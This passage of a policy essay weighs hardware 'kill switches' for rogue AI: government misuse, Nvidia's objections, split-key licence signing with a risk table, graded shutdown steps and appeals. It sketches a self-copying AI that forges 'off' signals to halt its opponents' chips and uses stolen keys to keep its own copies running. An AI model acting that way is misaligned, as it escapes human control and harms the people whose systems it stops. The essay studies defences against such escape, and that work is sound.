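A government could use the switch for purposes unrelated to rogue AI, such as punishing a company or pressuring another state in a trade dispute. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, makes a similar objection to H.R. 9917 in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is far more likely to misuse such a power than to stop a cyberattack with it. He also expects companies to meet the legal standard and then stop competing on safety.

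Thierer's first objection applies with more force to a chip switch, because a chip that loses its licence stops whether or not the company using it agrees. An order under H.R. 9917 has to go through a company, which can refuse, publicise the order and go to court.

Other countries have good reason to worry about this. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later published its statement rejecting all kill switches.

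Even unfounded suspicion of the off-switch could weaken the system by driving buyers in China or elsewhere to accelerators without one, which would give a self-copying AI more places to run. The countries least willing to accept a foreign off-switch are also likely to build their own chips.

Nvidia emphasized security more in its statement. It argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and compared the idea to the Clipper chip. Under that 1990s US plan, the government would have held a key to encrypted telephones. Researchers found weaknesses in the design, and the plan failed.

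Someone who could forge "off" signals could stop lawful chips or demand a ransom for leaving them alone, and someone who stole the key that approves licences could keep forbidden chips running. A self-copying AI might try to do both, using forged signals to shut down the chips of people fighting it and the stolen key to keep its own copies running.

Nvidia accepts some hardware controls over agents. In September 2026, it launched Sentry, which IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes as hardware-level protection that monitors agents and quarantines those that go outside their boundaries. The article presents Sentry among tools for companies' own IT teams. Nvidia seems to object specifically to a switch that is held by an outsider and that its customers could not refuse.

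A mistaken shutdown could also hurt people who depend on the machine. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned ITPro that a shutdown triggered too readily could disrupt companies' work overnight. The danger is greater for a hospital, where losing a system that doctors rely on could delay treatment. Detectors would produce many false alarms for every real copy, so officials who acted on every alarm would often shut down machines by mistake.

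### Splitting the keys

The standard protection against theft and misuse is to divide control among several parties. One method splits a key among seven holders so that any two can use it together, but one alone learns nothing about it. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but a single point doesn't reveal it because infinitely many lines pass through that point. Using a curve with more bends raises the number of holders who must cooperate. In a more secure version, each holder produces part of a signature, so nobody has to assemble the whole key.

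With expiring licences, the number of signatures required affects two dangers in opposite directions. If *n* parties hold keys and a renewal needs *k* signatures, a thief has to steal *k* keys to license a forbidden chip. But a group can also shut down every chip by refusing to sign:

parties needed to block all renewals = *n* − *k* + 1

The table assumes that there are seven parties, that a thief has a 10% chance of stealing each key, that each party is unavailable 1% of the time, and that all these events are independent.

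| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Parties that can halt every chip by refusing | Chance that too few parties are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | 7 | Almost zero |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 4 | 0.00003% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 3 | 0.003% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 1 | 6.8% |

Requiring signatures from four or five of the seven parties protects well against both dangers. This is a fairly convincing answer to Nvidia's complaint about a single point of attack, as long as the parties are independent. If all seven used the same software, an AI that found one flaw in it might get every key. The parties should therefore use different equipment and keep their keys off the internet where possible.

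Split keys protect less well against political misuse. Under a five-of-seven rule, three allied governments could halt everyone else's chips by refusing to sign renewals. Lowering the number of signatures required would make this harder, but it would also make it easier for a small group to approve a forbidden chip. Whatever the threshold, rival states would still have to agree on who holds the keys.

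The parties could reduce the danger by renewing licences automatically unless enough of them vote to put a particular chip on a refusal list. Listing a few chips in an emergency would need only a few votes, while stopping a whole country's chips would need votes from nearly all the parties. But the parties would have to keep the automatic system running, and a group large enough to block renewals could still switch off its part of the system.

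### Limits on what the switch may do

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues warn that badly designed controls on computing could harm privacy and concentrate power. They recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing, and adding legal and procedural safeguards to the controls that remain. They also discuss chips with licences that a regulator would renew, but caution that attackers might exploit them.

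That advice would protect most ordinary users, because the rules would not cover laptops or most office servers. But it is poorly suited to stopping replication, because a rule that exempted every small group of chips would exempt most copies. A better compromise would be to limit the switch to data-centre accelerators, regardless of how many are grouped together. This would cover the chips on which a copy runs fast, but not gaming cards or home devices.

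Regulators could also exempt hospitals and other essential services, but an AI might then look for exempt servers to hide on. It would be safer to keep those servers under the system and require a person to check with the owner before shutting one down. The owner should also have a backup ready, as H.R. 9917 suggests for services that depend on a model.

Public rules and a public log of every refusal would help with secret misuse. An owner whose chip stopped could see who had signed the decision and why, and other countries could check whether refusals followed the rules. But a log can't reveal a second, hidden switch, so China's complaint would remain even if the official system were completely open.

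### Matching the response to the evidence

Graded responses would let officials act early without doing much harm if they were wrong. A measure is worth taking if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm it is expected to cause:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the machine is running a rogue copy, *H* is the harm the measure would prevent if it is, and *C* is the harm it would cause if it isn't. Rearranging this gives the minimum probability:

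*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a copy would cause $10 million of harm if nobody stopped it. Disconnecting a lawful server from the internet for an hour might cost its owner $10,000. If disconnection prevented all of the harm, a 0.1% probability that the server was running a copy would justify it. That is about the share of a single detector's alarms that were correct in the earlier calculation. Stopping a server that a hospital relies on might cause $5 million of harm, so the probability would need to be 33%. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds would be large under most plausible assumptions.

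A sensible sequence would be to ask for fresh attestation, disconnect the server from outside networks, slow it down and finally refuse its licence, with each step requiring stronger evidence than the one before. Because an AI that copies itself quickly could spread between steps, disconnection should come early. It prevents further copying and disrupts less than a full stop, provided that the AI can't reverse it from the host.

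Appeals work best for mistakes that officials can undo. Under H.R. 9917, a company that took the full 48 hours to petition could get the Secretary's answer as late as a week after the order, and the model would stay off until then. That delay may be tolerable for a chatbot, but a hospital would need an answer in minutes. A company that lost a week's business would probably also want compensation, which an appeal alone does not provide.

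### What the safeguards leave unsolved

Splitting the keys among several people could make the theft of one key fairly harmless. A narrow scope and graded responses could prevent many mistaken shutdowns, but not all, because the decision would still depend on detectors that can't reliably recognise replication. Every new check also takes time. If five key holders had to study the evidence, confirm it with the owner and sign, they would struggle to finish before a fast-moving AI had copied itself again. Officials could agree in advance on a few narrow cases that allow an immediate stop, such as a private model running outside its developer's data centres.

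Misuse by a state, and suspicion of misuse, look harder to solve. Ansari considers the main objection to these mechanisms political, and the proposed safeguards support that view. These safeguards can limit what any one party does with the switch, but rival governments would still have to trust a chip that one of them designed. A treaty might create enough trust, at least among its signatories. Without one, a chip switch could realistically cover only the countries willing to accept it and the chips their companies make.
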